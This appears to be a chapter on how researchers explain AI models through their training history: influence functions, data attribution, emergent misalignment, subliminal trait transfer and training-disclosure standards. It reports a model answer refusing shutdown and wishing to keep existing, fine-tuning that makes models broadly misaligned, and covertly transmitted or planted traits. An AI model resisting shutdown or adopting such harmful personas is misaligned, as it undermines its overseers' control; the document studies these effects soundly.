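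If ε becomes 100 times smaller, the disc's area also becomes 100 times smaller, but the strip's becomes only 10 times smaller. In these simple cases, the local learning coefficient is the exponent of ε in the formula for the area, so it is 1 for the disc and 1/2 for the strip. The strip has the lower coefficient because only one of its weights affects the loss. Nobody can calculate such areas exactly for a large network, so researchers estimate the coefficient by sampling weights near the current ones.

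*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracks this coefficient during the training of a small language model. Plateaus in its curve divide training into five stages, and the researchers looked for changes in the model that coincided with these stages. In the first stage, the model learned which token tends to follow which. In the second, it learned longer common phrases and began to use information about a token's position. Previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one, formed in the third stage, and induction heads formed in the fourth.

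The order of the last two gives part of an explanation. To continue "Marie" with "Curie", an induction head has to find an earlier token that came after "Marie". It relies on the previous-token heads for that information, so it can do little until they exist. This explains why one component formed after another, but not why the first one formed.

The researchers found no significant change in the fifth stage, and they don't claim to have found every interesting change in the others. The coefficient can suggest that something changed before anyone knows what. To find out, the researchers had to use measurements designed for particular behaviours and heads, so any change they hadn't thought to measure would have gone unexplained.

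A refined version of the coefficient measures one component at a time, on data the researchers choose. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) reports that the curves for different attention heads start out similar, then diverge, with distinctive patterns for different types of head. It describes a leading hypothesis that heads specialise because of structure in the training data. Measuring a head on several kinds of data can show what it has specialised in, which is consistent with the hypothesis, but a direct test would remove that structure from the data and retrain the model.

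### How much of a large run researchers can explain

For a large training run, these methods can currently date a small number of features and abilities, with a precision that depends on which checkpoints researchers saved and analysed. The preposition feature in Pythia-1B mattered very little at 4 billion tokens and a lot at 286 billion, so it could have become important at any point in the last 98% of training. The choice of checkpoints can also change how features appear to develop. When He and colleagues included the earliest checkpoints of Pythia-1B, 24% of its readout features peaked early and then faded, compared with only 0.02% when they started at step 256.

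More computing power would help researchers work out when features form. Bayazit and colleagues estimate that a crosscoder for three checkpoints of a model with a billion weights takes about 12 hours on one graphics processor, which is little computation compared with training the model. They expect difficulties with many checkpoints of models above 7 billion weights, but suggest a way to reduce these difficulties. People would also have to check far more labels.

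Explaining why a feature formed usually requires changing something about the training and running it again. This is practical for a model with 31 million weights, but rarely for one with billions. Researchers therefore look for causes in small models and have to assume that large models work the same way. The assumption seems reasonable for induction heads, at least, because they appear in transformers of very different sizes. There is no comparable evidence for most features of a large model.

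All of these studies provide best-case transparency, because each explains a chosen part of a model or of its training. The dictionaries of He and colleagues account for 81% to 92% of the variation in the readout over training. That is enough to describe the readout's main changes, but anyone claiming that a feature never formed anywhere would also have to account for the remaining variation and all the other layers. The studies also concentrate on pre-training, while developers shape much of a model's behaviour towards users in later stages. Nobody could use current methods to show that a large model did not become deceptive during training.

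The wrong date for a battle is a more realistic target. A researcher with enough checkpoints could test each one and find the first that rates the wrong date as more likely than the right one. She could then use probes to check whether the association had formed in the hidden states earlier. If this narrowed the search to 1,000 steps of the smaller Olmo 3 model's pre-training, those steps would still contain about 4.2 billion tokens, and she could not tell from the checkpoints which of them the model learned the date from.

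## Explaining a model's behaviour by its training

When a model gives the wrong date for a battle, we can explain the mistake by the model's present mechanism, describing how its features and weights turn the question into that date. We can also explain it by the model's training history, describing which training examples led the model to the date and what it would have answered without them.

As Søgaard's case of lucky starting weights showed, how transparent a network's training is and how readable the network is are independent, because networks with identical weights are equally hard to read whatever their histories. In practice, though, knowing the history can help researchers decide what to test. Someone who knows that most of the training photographs of malignant lesions contained a ruler will think of testing whether the skin lesion classifier responds to rulers.

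A training history also shows how the model would have turned out with other data, which no description of the mechanism does. Even with a complete account of the weights, a developer could not tell whether deleting a certain web page would make the next version give the right date.

### Leaving one example out

Training data attribution means estimating how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour. The usual definition, which Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, call classical influence, compares a model trained on all the data with one trained on all the data except that example:

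effect of removing example *j* = measurement without *j* − measurement with all the data

(They subtract in the other order, which only reverses the sign.) The measurement can be any number that describes the model. If the model gives the wrong date a probability of 30%, and would give it 24% without a certain web page in its training data, the effect of removing the page is −6 percentage points.

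Measuring this directly takes a new training run for every example, which nobody could afford for a dataset of billions of documents.

Even with unlimited money, the definition can also miss the cause of a mistake when many examples teach the same thing. Suppose 40 web pages copied the wrong date from one another. If we delete one page, the model still learns the wrong date from the other 39, so each page has an effect close to zero, although together they caused the mistake. Researchers can instead measure the effect of removing a whole group, but they have to choose which group, and even 40 pages can form about a trillion groups.

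### The influence function

Researchers usually estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining. The best-known method, the influence function, comes from statistics. It works out how the trained weights would respond if the example counted slightly less in the loss, and assumes that the response continues in a straight line until the example no longer counts at all. For one of *n* examples:

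change in the weights when *j* is removed ≈ (1/*n*) × *H*⁻¹ × *g*ⱼ

Here *g*ⱼ is the gradient of the loss on example *j*, and *H*, the Hessian, describes how the gradient of the average loss changes as the weights change. We calculate both at the trained weights. With only one weight, *H* is a single number, the curvature of the average loss, and multiplying by *H*⁻¹ means dividing by that number.

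The mean of a few numbers is a model simple enough to check. Suppose the data are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the model predicts the same number θ for everything. With squared error as the loss, the best θ is the mean, which is 4. The gradient of the loss on the last example is 2 × (4 − 10) = −12, and the curvature of the average loss is 2. The estimated effect of removing the 10 is therefore:

(1/4) × (−12/2) = −1.5

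In fact, the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so removing the 10 changes the mean by −2.

The estimate falls short because the remaining examples count for more as the 10 counts for less. If we take away a share ε of the total loss by making the 10 count less, the mean changes by exactly −6ε/(1 − ε), but the influence function gives −6ε. Removing the 10 completely means ε = 1/4. With a million examples instead of four, the estimate for removing one would be off by one part in a million. But if we remove a fifth of the data, the estimated change in the mean will be 20% too small, however large the dataset is.

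For a network, researchers also need to know how the measured behaviour responds to a change in each weight. They multiply each weight's estimated change by this response and add up the results. *H* is the difficult part because it has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, it would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

The derivation also assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training finds it. This holds for the mean but not for deep networks, so Mlodozeniec and colleagues find it surprising that influence functions work for networks at all. They partly explain this by comparing influence functions with unrolled differentiation, a method that follows an example's effect through every step of an actual training run. They prove that, under certain conditions, influence functions approximate the results of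 unrolled differentiation when training is long enough.

### Applying the method to language models

Before 2023, researchers had applied influence functions only to models with up to 300 million weights. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, found an approximation of *H* that worked for language models with up to 52 billion weights. In one test, they took a conversation in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down and says it would like to continue existing and learning, and looked for the training passages that most encouraged this answer.

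For a model with 810 million weights, the 20 most influential passages shared short strings of words with the answer, such as "continue existing", but had little to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican churches in colonial America. For the model with 52 billion weights, the most influential passage came from a story in which a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay, and the next described a man close to death in a desert. Grosse and colleagues concluded that larger models generalise more abstractly. They also found that influence was spread over many passages, which suggests that models don't usually produce their answers by memorising a handful of texts.

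Grosse and colleagues acknowledged that they could search only a fraction of the pre-training data, and that they calculated influence on the pre-trained model although a fine-tuned one had given the answer. Earlier research had also found that influence functions for networks are a poor match for the results of retraining. Grosse and colleagues therefore interpreted their estimates as describing small adjustments around the final weights, and expected them to miss larger events, such as the formation of a new circuit. The spaceship story is a plausible source of the assistant's answer, but they did not retrain the model without it.

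Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) were more pessimistic. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, they found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tested. They attributed this partly to errors in approximating *H* and partly to fine-tuning that may have stopped before the loss reached a minimum. Most fundamentally, they argued that a change in a model's weights need not correspond to a change in its behaviour.

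A method published a year later shows that much of the trouble came from the approximations. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) calculate the influence function exactly for a single run by working back through every step of training. They repeatedly removed a random 1% of an image classifier's training data, retrained it, and compared the new loss with their prediction. The predicted and actual losses had a correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier methods. For a language model with about 2 billion weights, fine-tuned to follow instructions, the correlation was 0.97, and the earlier methods did no better than guessing.

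These results are impressive, but the method has strict requirements. Each retraining must use the same starting weights and the same order of data. Changing an example's importance must also have a smooth effect, which it does not in many standard training procedures unless developers modify them. Even an exact influence function is a straight-line estimate, so it would still give −1.5 for the mean of the four numbers. It works better for removing 1% of the data than for removing half.

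### Matching answers to training text

A researcher who wants to know where the wrong date came from could also search the training data for it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this for three earlier OLMo models. The training data for one of them contain 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool highlights long and unusual stretches of a model's answer that occur word for word in the data, and shows up to ten documents that contain each one.

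The search is fast because Liu and colleagues sorted the whole text in advance. Their index lists every position in the data, ordered alphabetically by the text that starts there, so the tool can find a phrase much as a person finds a word in a dictionary. The search takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of average length.

In one example, the model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the tool found documents containing the same words. Liu and colleagues warn against interpreting such documents as the cause of the answer. The model may have been trained on hundreds of differently worded documents about the tower, in which case it would have written the same sentence without training on the ones the tool displayed. The matches are also not always relevant. Another language model rated the top document's relevance at 1.82 on average, on a scale from 0 to 3.

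A document can also influence an answer without sharing its wording. *OLMoTrace* has particular trouble with code that has renamed variables, according to *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026). Every new name breaks the match, so a long piece of code matches only in short fragments that many documents share, and the true source no longer ranks first.

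Influence functions have a related bias. When researchers start from a single answer, the top-ranked examples often resemble it only on the surface, as the passage about Anglican churches did. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a simple word-matching method rivalled or beat influence-based methods at finding the sources of facts. For the battle, a search is probably the best place to start. If it turns up 40 pages with the wrong date, the researcher can remove them, retrain the model and check whether it still gives that date.

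### Different runs, different attributions

A training example can affect a model's behaviour in one run but not in another. The three-example perceptron labels the point (−1, 2) as +1 if it learns from the data in the order *b*, *a*, *d*. If we remove *b*, it learns from *a* first and labels the point −1. With the order *b*, *d*, *a*, the label is also +1, but removing *b* doesn't change it, because *d* takes over its role. We therefore have to specify the run before we can say whether *b* caused the label.

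Mlodozeniec and colleagues reply that attribution should describe the results of many possible runs. The perceptron gives the label +1 in four of its six possible orders, and in one of two without *b*. Including *b* therefore raises the chance of the label from 1/2 to 2/3, which is a definite answer even though *b* matters in only one order out of six. Such an account can also include effects that an average would miss. In a small test they ran, removing one example barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more between runs.

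Ilyas and Engstrom object that this describes the training procedure, whereas people often want to know about a particular model. Suppose three runs on the same data give the wrong date a probability of 30%, 40% and 50%. The best prediction from the data alone is 40%, and no method of attribution can explain why the runs differ, because all three used the same data. Ilyas and Engstrom avoid this problem by fixing the starting weights and the order of the training data, so that only the data can make a difference. They add that anyone who wants the average effect can repeat the calculation for several runs.

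Both approaches are useful. A developer choosing data for the next model needs to know what usually happens across training runs. Someone investigating a mistake by a deployed model needs to know what happened in the run that trained that model. The developers can provide this only if they recorded how the run started and the order of the training data.

How much attributions vary depends partly on how specific they are. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) reports that, in small image classifiers, scores for individual examples changed with the make-up of the batches and, to a greater extent, with the starting weights. Results for whole domains of text are steadier. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that which domains contributed most, and when, stayed largely the same across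 starting weights and data orders. Data order seemed to matter slightly more than starting weights. A run in which training failed had a visibly different pattern.

Reinforcement learning adds more randomness, because the model generates much of its own training data. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested attribution in this setting by planting a behaviour with a known cause. A language model with 1.5 billion weights first saw ten examples in which the made-up word "frobnitz" led to the answer "QZXBT". During the first 200 of 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, half of its answers were eligible for a bonus if they contained "QZXBT". In a closely matched earlier experiment, retraining without the rewarded answers made the behaviour 15 to 35 percentage points less frequent, while removing the same number of randomly chosen answers had no effect.

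Attribution methods seemed to find the rewarded answers at more than four times the rate of chance, but ranking the training steps only by the size of their gradients did about as well, and beat the best of these methods in two of three runs. As with Olmo 3, a group of answers produced no update if they all had the same score. The bonus made the scores within a group differ, so a large gradient showed that the model had learned something at that step, but not what it had learned.

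Nautiyal then compared individual answers within a group, after correcting for how fluent they were. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the main method scored 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 in the three runs. With fresh answers from the second model, its score fell from 0.62 to 0.53, which is not clearly better than chance. Nautiyal needed fresh answers because the training logs held only hashes of the original ones. This is one researcher's test of a single planted behaviour in a small model, but it gives good reason to distrust any attribution in reinforcement learning that rests on one run.

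### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports it in a fairly large model, with 70 billion weights, whose rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7% after fine-tuning on risky financial data.

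This is a good test of explaining behaviour by training, because the fine-tuning data are small and clearly responsible. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* that harmless versions of the same data don't have a comparable effect, and neither does insecure code when the prompt gives teaching as its purpose. It is still an open question which of the bad examples cause the damage.

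Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice in one pass. They asked it 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world and whether pressure in the chest needs urgent help. Another language model graded ten answers to each question from 0 to 9 on how well they fitted human values, and a score below 3 counted as misaligned. More than 95% of the original model's answers were aligned, but about 45% of the fine-tuned model's were misaligned.

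The researchers estimated how much each piece of advice had contributed, removed a fifth of the data, and fine-tuned the original model again. They repeated each test 12 times, with different starting values and data orders. For comparison, they also used WildGuard, a program that rates how harmful a text is, to choose which examples to remove.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
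| None | About 45% |
| A random 20% | About 45% |
| The 20% with the most influence | About 40% |
| The 20% with the least influence | Almost 55% |
| The 20% WildGuard rated most harmful | No significant change |
| The 20% WildGuard rated least harmful | About 47% |

The estimates were also predictive in the middle of the ranking. When Paulo and colleagues sorted the examples by influence and trained on one tenth at a time, the misalignment rate generally rose from the least to the most influential tenth. The top tenth produced a rate about 20 percentage points higher than a random tenth did, and the bottom tenth about 20 points lower. Influence scores for the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85 across seeds, so attribution was much more stable than in Nautiyal's tests of reinforcement learning.

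This is strong evidence because it comes from actual retraining, but it doesn't trace the misalignment to a few examples. After the researchers removed the most influential fifth of the data, about 40% of the answers were still misaligned. Training on a random 5% of the data, or about 295 examples, produced slightly more misalignment than training on the full set. The pieces of bad advice are evidently interchangeable, like the 40 web pages with the same wrong date.

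Influence also depends on the model. For the career advice, different models' scores were sometimes negatively correlated, and other models' scores were generally less effective than Olmo's own for choosing which of Olmo's examples to remove. A developer therefore can't identify the dangerous examples once and use the same list for every model.

Kowal and colleagues tried to trace behaviour more directly by measuring each training example's influence on a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a concept such as "evil", rather than its influence on particular answers. They tested this on four datasets, each half harmless and half misaligned, by removing examples and retraining. Their method worked best on all four. It took 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples, about as long as ordinary influence functions. A shortcut that only checks how strongly each example activates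 the "evil" direction took 57 seconds and was often comparable to influence functions in quality. At those rates, the 2.25 million fine-tuning examples of Olmo 3 would take about 30 days with the full method and a day and a half with the shortcut.

None of these rankings explains why fine-tuning on bad career advice affects answers about chest pain. One hypothesis is that the model already represents a harmful persona from its earlier training, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens this persona as a whole. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found some support for the role of earlier training. Misalignment varied across questions, and the model's internal activity on a question before the narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. If the hypothesis is right, much of the explanation lies in trillions of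 tokens of pre-training data, and nobody can find it by comparing 5,900 pieces of career advice with one another.

### Subliminal learning

Alex Cloud and colleagues described an even stranger case in 2025. They found that a language model can pass on a trait to another model through data that seem unrelated to the trait, and they called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* to find out when it happens.

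Researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, for example wolves, and had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They threw out every continuation that contained anything except numbers and separators, and kept 10,000. They then fine-tuned a "student", which had never seen the instruction about wolves, on these numbers alone, and asked it 50 questions about its favourite animal, 100 times each. The share of answers that mentioned wolves was 8.9% before fine-tuning and could be over 50% afterwards.

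The effect depended heavily on the fine-tuning method. Nief and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to each table of weights. The addition is the product of two thin tables, and its rank is their shorter dimension. For a table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts a million numbers, whereas LoRA with a rank of 8 trains only 16,000. With a rank of 2, the student mentioned wolves in 1% of its answers. The figure rose to 50.4% at a rank of 32 and fell to 10.3% at a rank of 512. With full fine-tuning, subliminal learning disappeared.

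The effect depended just as much on the prompt. During fine-tuning, each example began with the model's standard instruction, "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." When the researchers left this out of the test, the rank-32 student mentioned wolves only 12.9% of the time. In tests with cats and eagles, they also switched the LoRA addition on and off at different words. Most of the effect remained when the addition was on only at the word "Qwen", and the effect disappeared when it was on at every word except that one.

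We can learn from this student's mechanism that its preference is tied to the word "Qwen", which we would never have guessed from the list of numbers. But we need the training history to learn that the preference came from an instruction to the teacher, because no inspection of the student's weights would reveal that instruction.

The experiments also show a limit of attributing behaviour to data alone. The same kind of data gave a student a strong preference for wolves at one rank and almost none at another, so the preference came from the data together with the rest of the training regime. Leaving out one sequence at a time, with the rank and the prompt fixed, would not have shown this.

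Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of LoRA. That fits their results on models whose weights they could download, some of which, such as Llama 3.1, did not show the effect. But Cloud and colleagues had found strong and consistent effects using OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI does not disclose how the service trains models, so Nief and colleagues could not check whether their explanation holds there. By contrast, other researchers have found emergent misalignment after full fine-tuning as well as after LoRA.

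### What reading all the data would have revealed

In both cases, a person could have read the fine-tuning data in full, so sheer volume was not the obstacle.

Someone who read the career advice would have seen at once that it was bad, and would probably have expected, correctly, that the model would give bad career advice too. But they would have had little reason to expect harmful answers to medical questions unless they already knew about emergent misalignment.

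She would also have had trouble picking out the worst examples, because a text's apparent harmfulness is evidently only a rough guide to what a model will learn from it. Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the advice for how wrong, harmful, subtle and overconfident it was, and how vulnerable the person asking for it seemed. The more influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but the connection was only moderate, and choosing examples by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than choosing them by influence. They also tested a mix of equal amounts of bad and good advice. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, and better than influence scores did, yet filtering by influence changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering with WildGuard.

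Someone reading the number sequences would have found no sign of the trait. According to earlier work that Nief and colleagues cite, the student picks up the trait from the few places where the teacher writes a different digit from the one the student would have written, and the effect disappears if the student doesn't train on those places. These digits look like any others on the page, so finding them requires running both models and comparing their predictions. A note that the numbers came from a model instructed to love wolves would have been a better warning than the numbers.

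Developers often train on text from other models, as the Olmo team did, and filter that text by its content to keep out unwanted traits. Nief and colleagues' results suggest that hidden traits rarely persist when the prompt or training method changes, but a content filter would miss any that did.

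## What information a transparent training process must expose

The number sequences from the teacher model that favored wolves showed that the amount a developer publishes is a poor measure of how transparent its training is. A better measure is whether people can use the published material to answer their questions about the model.

Some purposes require much more information about training than others. A hospital manager may want to judge a company's claim that its diagnostic model works for children. A university group may want to repeat the training. A researcher may want to study how the model developed, for example to find out when it began to respond to rulers.

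### Eleven kinds of information

The table sorts the information by these three purposes. "Repeat" means training a comparable model, since an exact copy also depends on the order in which the hardware adds numbers. A reinforcement learning environment is the setting in which a model practises, such as a simulated computer with a task and a program that checks the result.

| Information | Question it answers | What outsiders can't tell without it | Needed to |
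|---|---|---|---|
| Data sources and how the developer obtained them | Whose writing, pictures or records did the model learn from, and with what permission? | Whether the data cover the people the model will serve | Judge |
| Filtering and mixing | What did the developer remove or emphasise? | Whether a gap in the model's knowledge comes from the sources or from the developer's choices | Judge (description), repeat (code) |
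| The data as used, in order | Did the model see this text, how often and when? | Whether a test score reflects ability or memory | Judge claims about particular texts, repeat |
| Synthetic data and teacher models | Which other models shaped this one? | Whether another model's traits may have carried over | Judge (names), repeat (texts) |
| Objectives, reward models, graders and reinforcement learning environments | What did the training reward? | Whether the scoring encouraged an odd behaviour | Judge (description), repeat (working copies) |
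| Instructions to human raters | What did "better" mean to the people who compared answers? | Whose standards the model learned | Judge, repeat |
| Code, settings and random seeds | What did the computers actually do? | Whether the developer ran the method it describes | Repeat |
| Hardware | Which machines did the work, and how many? | Why a second run gives different weights, and what the run cost | Repeat |
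| Logs, failed runs and restarts | How many attempts did the result take, and what went wrong? | Whether a good result was luck | Judge (number of attempts), study (logs) |
| Checkpoints | When did an ability or a feature appear? | The order in which abilities formed | Study |
| Intended behaviour and reasons for choices | Did the developer want this, and why? | Whether a behaviour is a fault or a decision | Judge |

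Developers can easily overlook the instructions to raters, because a preference dataset looks complete without them. The dataset records only which answer raters preferred, and that choice can depend on the instructions. Given a two-line answer and a two-page one, raters told to consider busy readers will prefer the short answer, while raters told to reward thoroughness will prefer the long one.

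Failed runs matter even to someone who cares only about the final model. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a model with different settings that make no difference to performance. Each version has an expected test score of 60, with a standard deviation of 2 points due to chance. The best of the 20 will typically score about 63.7. If the team publishes only that run, readers will probably credit its settings with an improvement of nearly four points.

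Someone who can repeat a training run may still be unable to judge it. The code for the hospital's referral system would show that a missed illness counts ten times as much as a needless referral, but not whether doctors agreed on that ratio or a programmer typed it in as a placeholder.

### What the weights leave out

Many companies release open-weight models, letting people download the weights but publishing little about the training. Of the eleven kinds of information, the weights supply only the last checkpoint. A company may not release even a checkpoint from the end of pre-training. Ettinger and colleagues note that this checkpoint is missing for Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, so outsiders can't separate what that model learned in pre-training from what it learned later. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) lists a smaller Qwen 3 model as trained on 36 trillion tokens, six times as many as the smaller Olmo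 3, but such a total doesn't show which texts the company used.

This gap can spoil research that seems to need only the weights. Suppose a test has 500 questions and a model can answer 60% of them. If it memorised the answers to 100 of the questions during training, it gets those right and 240 of the other 400, for a score of 68%. According to Ettinger and colleagues, similar contamination has misled researchers studying reinforcement learning. When a model's mid-training data contained the test, rewarding it for the wrong things could raise its score as much as rewarding it for correct answers. Researchers with only the weights could suspect this but couldn't check the training data. The Olmo team therefore released a version of its model for such studies, Olmo 3 RL-Zero, with prompts the team had checked for overlap with the earlier training data.

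Open-weight models have become more common relative to models with public data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, using human annotations of 2,875 of the most downloaded models. Models that disclosed available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. This is partly because people now download different kinds of models. In the earlier period, most downloads were of small models that classify or compare texts and images, with 217 million weights on average. Publishing the data for a small model is much easier than publishing it for a chat assistant.

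### Datasheets and model cards

Under the first widely known standards, developers were to provide documents but could decide whether to release the training material itself. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, in which the makers of a dataset explain how they produced it and what it is suitable for. Mei and colleagues distinguish two functions of a datasheet, which are to give developers enough context to use the data properly and to state which purposes the data suit. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, which are short documents on a model's intended use, performance and limits.

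Datasheets and model cards both help readers judge a claim. A datasheet that gives the ages of the patients in a dataset, for example, would let a hospital manager see whether it includes children. But the developer decides how much to write. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten model cards with 43 requirements drawn mostly from ethical guidelines. Five of the cards came from lists that earlier studies had praised, and five came from models trending on Hugging Face. All ten included some information on the quality of the data, the training process or the results. Six assessed the risks of using the model, but none explained how its developers would keep it accurate over time. The researchers recorded only whether a subject was present, so a single sentence about the training data could count as much as ten pages.

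### Two standards for open models

Later standards require developers to provide the material too. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the accepted definition of open-source software, published its Open Source AI Definition 1.0 in 2024. Under this definition, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share an open-source AI system. To make that possible, the developer must provide the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system.

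*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) sorts releases into three classes, which together cover 17 components. Class III, the lowest, requires the model's architecture, its final weights and some documentation. Class II adds the code for training and testing. Class I adds the datasets, the code that prepared them, and the intermediate checkpoints and logs.

| | Open Source AI Definition 1.0 | Framework, Class II | Framework, Class I |
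|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Full description, and where to get whatever others can obtain | Summary in a data card | Datasets, under any licence |
| Code for filtering the data | Required | Not required | Required |
| Training code | Required | Required | Required |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Mentioned as an example | Recommended | Required |
| Training logs | Not mentioned | Recommended | Required |
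| How people labelled the data | Part of the data description | Not mentioned | Labels, but not the raters' instructions |

The definition is thus stricter than Class II about data and looser than Class I about the history of the run. A Class II release may let someone run the same training program on other data, but not repeat the training. Class I is the only one of the three that supports the study of a model's development. Neither standard explicitly covers the order of the data, the failed runs or the reasons behind a developer's choices, and neither treats reinforcement learning environments as a separate category. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* describes a consensus that the key elements of an AI system are training data, code and weights. This list omits much of what people need to judge a model, above all what its developers wanted.

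White and colleagues use "openness" for the licence and "completeness" for how many components a developer releases. Their "completeness" is closer to what Nyrup calls openness. A component with a restrictive licence doesn't count towards any class, which is why they consider the language model BLOOM only "source-available". Excluding such components makes sense if the aim is to let people build on a model, but the licence matters less for transparency, because a researcher can learn as much about a training run from code she may read but not sell. The framework relies on developers to classify their own models and on other people to dispute false claims.

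### Must developers release the data?

The most disputed part of the Open Source AI Definition is that a developer can satisfy it without releasing all the training data. The Open Source Initiative argues in its FAQ, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, that training data are not equivalent to source code. Programmers edit source code to change a program, but people who modify a model don't necessarily go back to its original data. Volunteers who helped draft the definition rated the code for training and data processing as more important than the data for modifying a system.

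The Open Source Initiative also has legal reasons for not requiring every dataset to be public. Hospitals can't publish patients' records, and a text may be in the public domain in one country and under copyright in another. All Things Open, a publisher on open-source software, points out that the European Union's exceptions for text and data mining allow developers to train on copyrighted works but not to redistribute them. If open-source AI required every dataset to be public, nobody could make an open-source model for medicine from private records. Developers who name their sources also take a risk. The initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information* suggests that proprietary models were probably trained on the same questionable texts found in public datasets, but that this is much harder to prove.

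Critics reply that people can't fully study a model without its data. In ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is "flawed", experts say*, the entrepreneur Peter Zaitsev says that a model whose training data are not freely available to everyone "is not the same as 'open source'". A rival draft, *OSAID v1RC2 STRAW*, would have required the training dataset as well as the information about it. The final version had support from developers who keep their data secret, but Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data* also reports an endorsement from EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia, whose own training data are public.

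The Open Source Initiative's documents differ slightly on what a developer must share. The definition requires a list of all publicly available training data and where to obtain them. The FAQ also requires the developer to share any data that are legally free to copy and redistribute. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025) likewise summarise the requirement as the complete list of data, plus the dataset "when allowed".

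Much of the disagreement comes from a question that someone raised on the organisation's forum, in *The data requirement*, about what purpose the information must be detailed enough to serve. An early draft only listed facts to disclose. Under the final definition, the information must be detailed enough for someone to build a substantially equivalent system, and a good description may be enough for that. But two models can be equivalent by most measures and still behave differently in particular cases, as Summers and Dinneen's image classifiers did. An equivalent model may therefore not help a hospital find out why its own model misdiagnosed a patient, because the equivalent model may well have diagnosed that patient correctly.

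Even an honest description of the training data leaves out whatever the developer hasn't noticed, such as thousands of copies of one advertisement. A novelist also can't tell from a phrase like "books from the web" whether her novel was included. A description is enough to judge general claims, such as whether a model learned from children's records. But to check a claim about a particular text, or to find what the developer has missed, somebody needs access to the data. For patients' records, that might be a regulator or an ethics committee rather than the public.

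### Olmo 3, item by item

Olmo 3 shows how much a developer can expose when it tries to expose everything. Ettinger and colleagues released two versions of each data collection. The "mix" is the data the model trained on, although the released pre-training mix is a reconstruction. The "pool" is the larger set from which they chose the mix. For pre-training, the pool has about 9 trillion tokens and the mix has 5.9 trillion. Outsiders can compare the two to see what the team left out or repeated. The pool contains only text that had already passed the filters, so to see what the filters removed, an outsider would have to run the published filtering code on the original web archive.

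Because of the reconstruction, the exact data and their order are among the weaker items. The first *OLMo* (2024) came with tools for reproducing the full order of the training data and looking up the data used at each step. A researcher who found that an error appeared between two checkpoints could use these tools to read the texts from that interval.

The release includes the finished synthetic examples and names the teacher models, but the teachers' training data remain unknown. The training code and reinforcement learning prompts are public. No human raters compared answers for the preference pairs, so there are no rater instructions to publish. Human judgement probably still influenced the pairs through the Alibaba and DeepSeek models that wrote or graded many of the answers, and the Olmo team can't disclose the instructions those companies gave their raters.

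A training plan isn't a substitute for a record of the run. According to the published settings, the larger model's learning rate was meant to fall from 0.0006 to 0.00006, but it ended at 0.0000621 because the team stopped the run early. The difference in learning rate is small, but anyone who followed the plan would have trained on about 0.4 trillion more tokens than the team did.

The hardware information is detailed enough to check. The team pre-trained the larger model for about 9.5 days on 512 processors and another 35 days on 1,024, and reports a speed of 1,960 tokens per second per processor. At that speed throughout, the model would have processed about 6.9 trillion tokens. It processed 5.5 trillion, so crashes and other interruptions seem to have wasted about a fifth of the capacity.

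Ettinger and colleagues published training logs for the base models and the versions developed from them, and described several setbacks, including at least a day of reinforcement learning lost to instability. They also explain that they developed the training recipe on models with 7 billion weights or fewer and then quickly applied it to the larger one. The reason for a particular setting in the larger model may therefore be found in an experiment on a much smaller model.

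The report explains many choices, including some that depended on judgement. To decide which data to use, the team needed average test scores, so it had to choose how to group the tests. It used 23,000 scores from 70 other models and put two tests in the same group if they ranked those models similarly. Then it moved a few tests by hand. The grouping can affect what a model learns. If there are three mathematics tests and one programming test, a plain average gives mathematics three quarters of the weight, but an average of the two groups gives it half. A data mixture with more code would look better under the second method.

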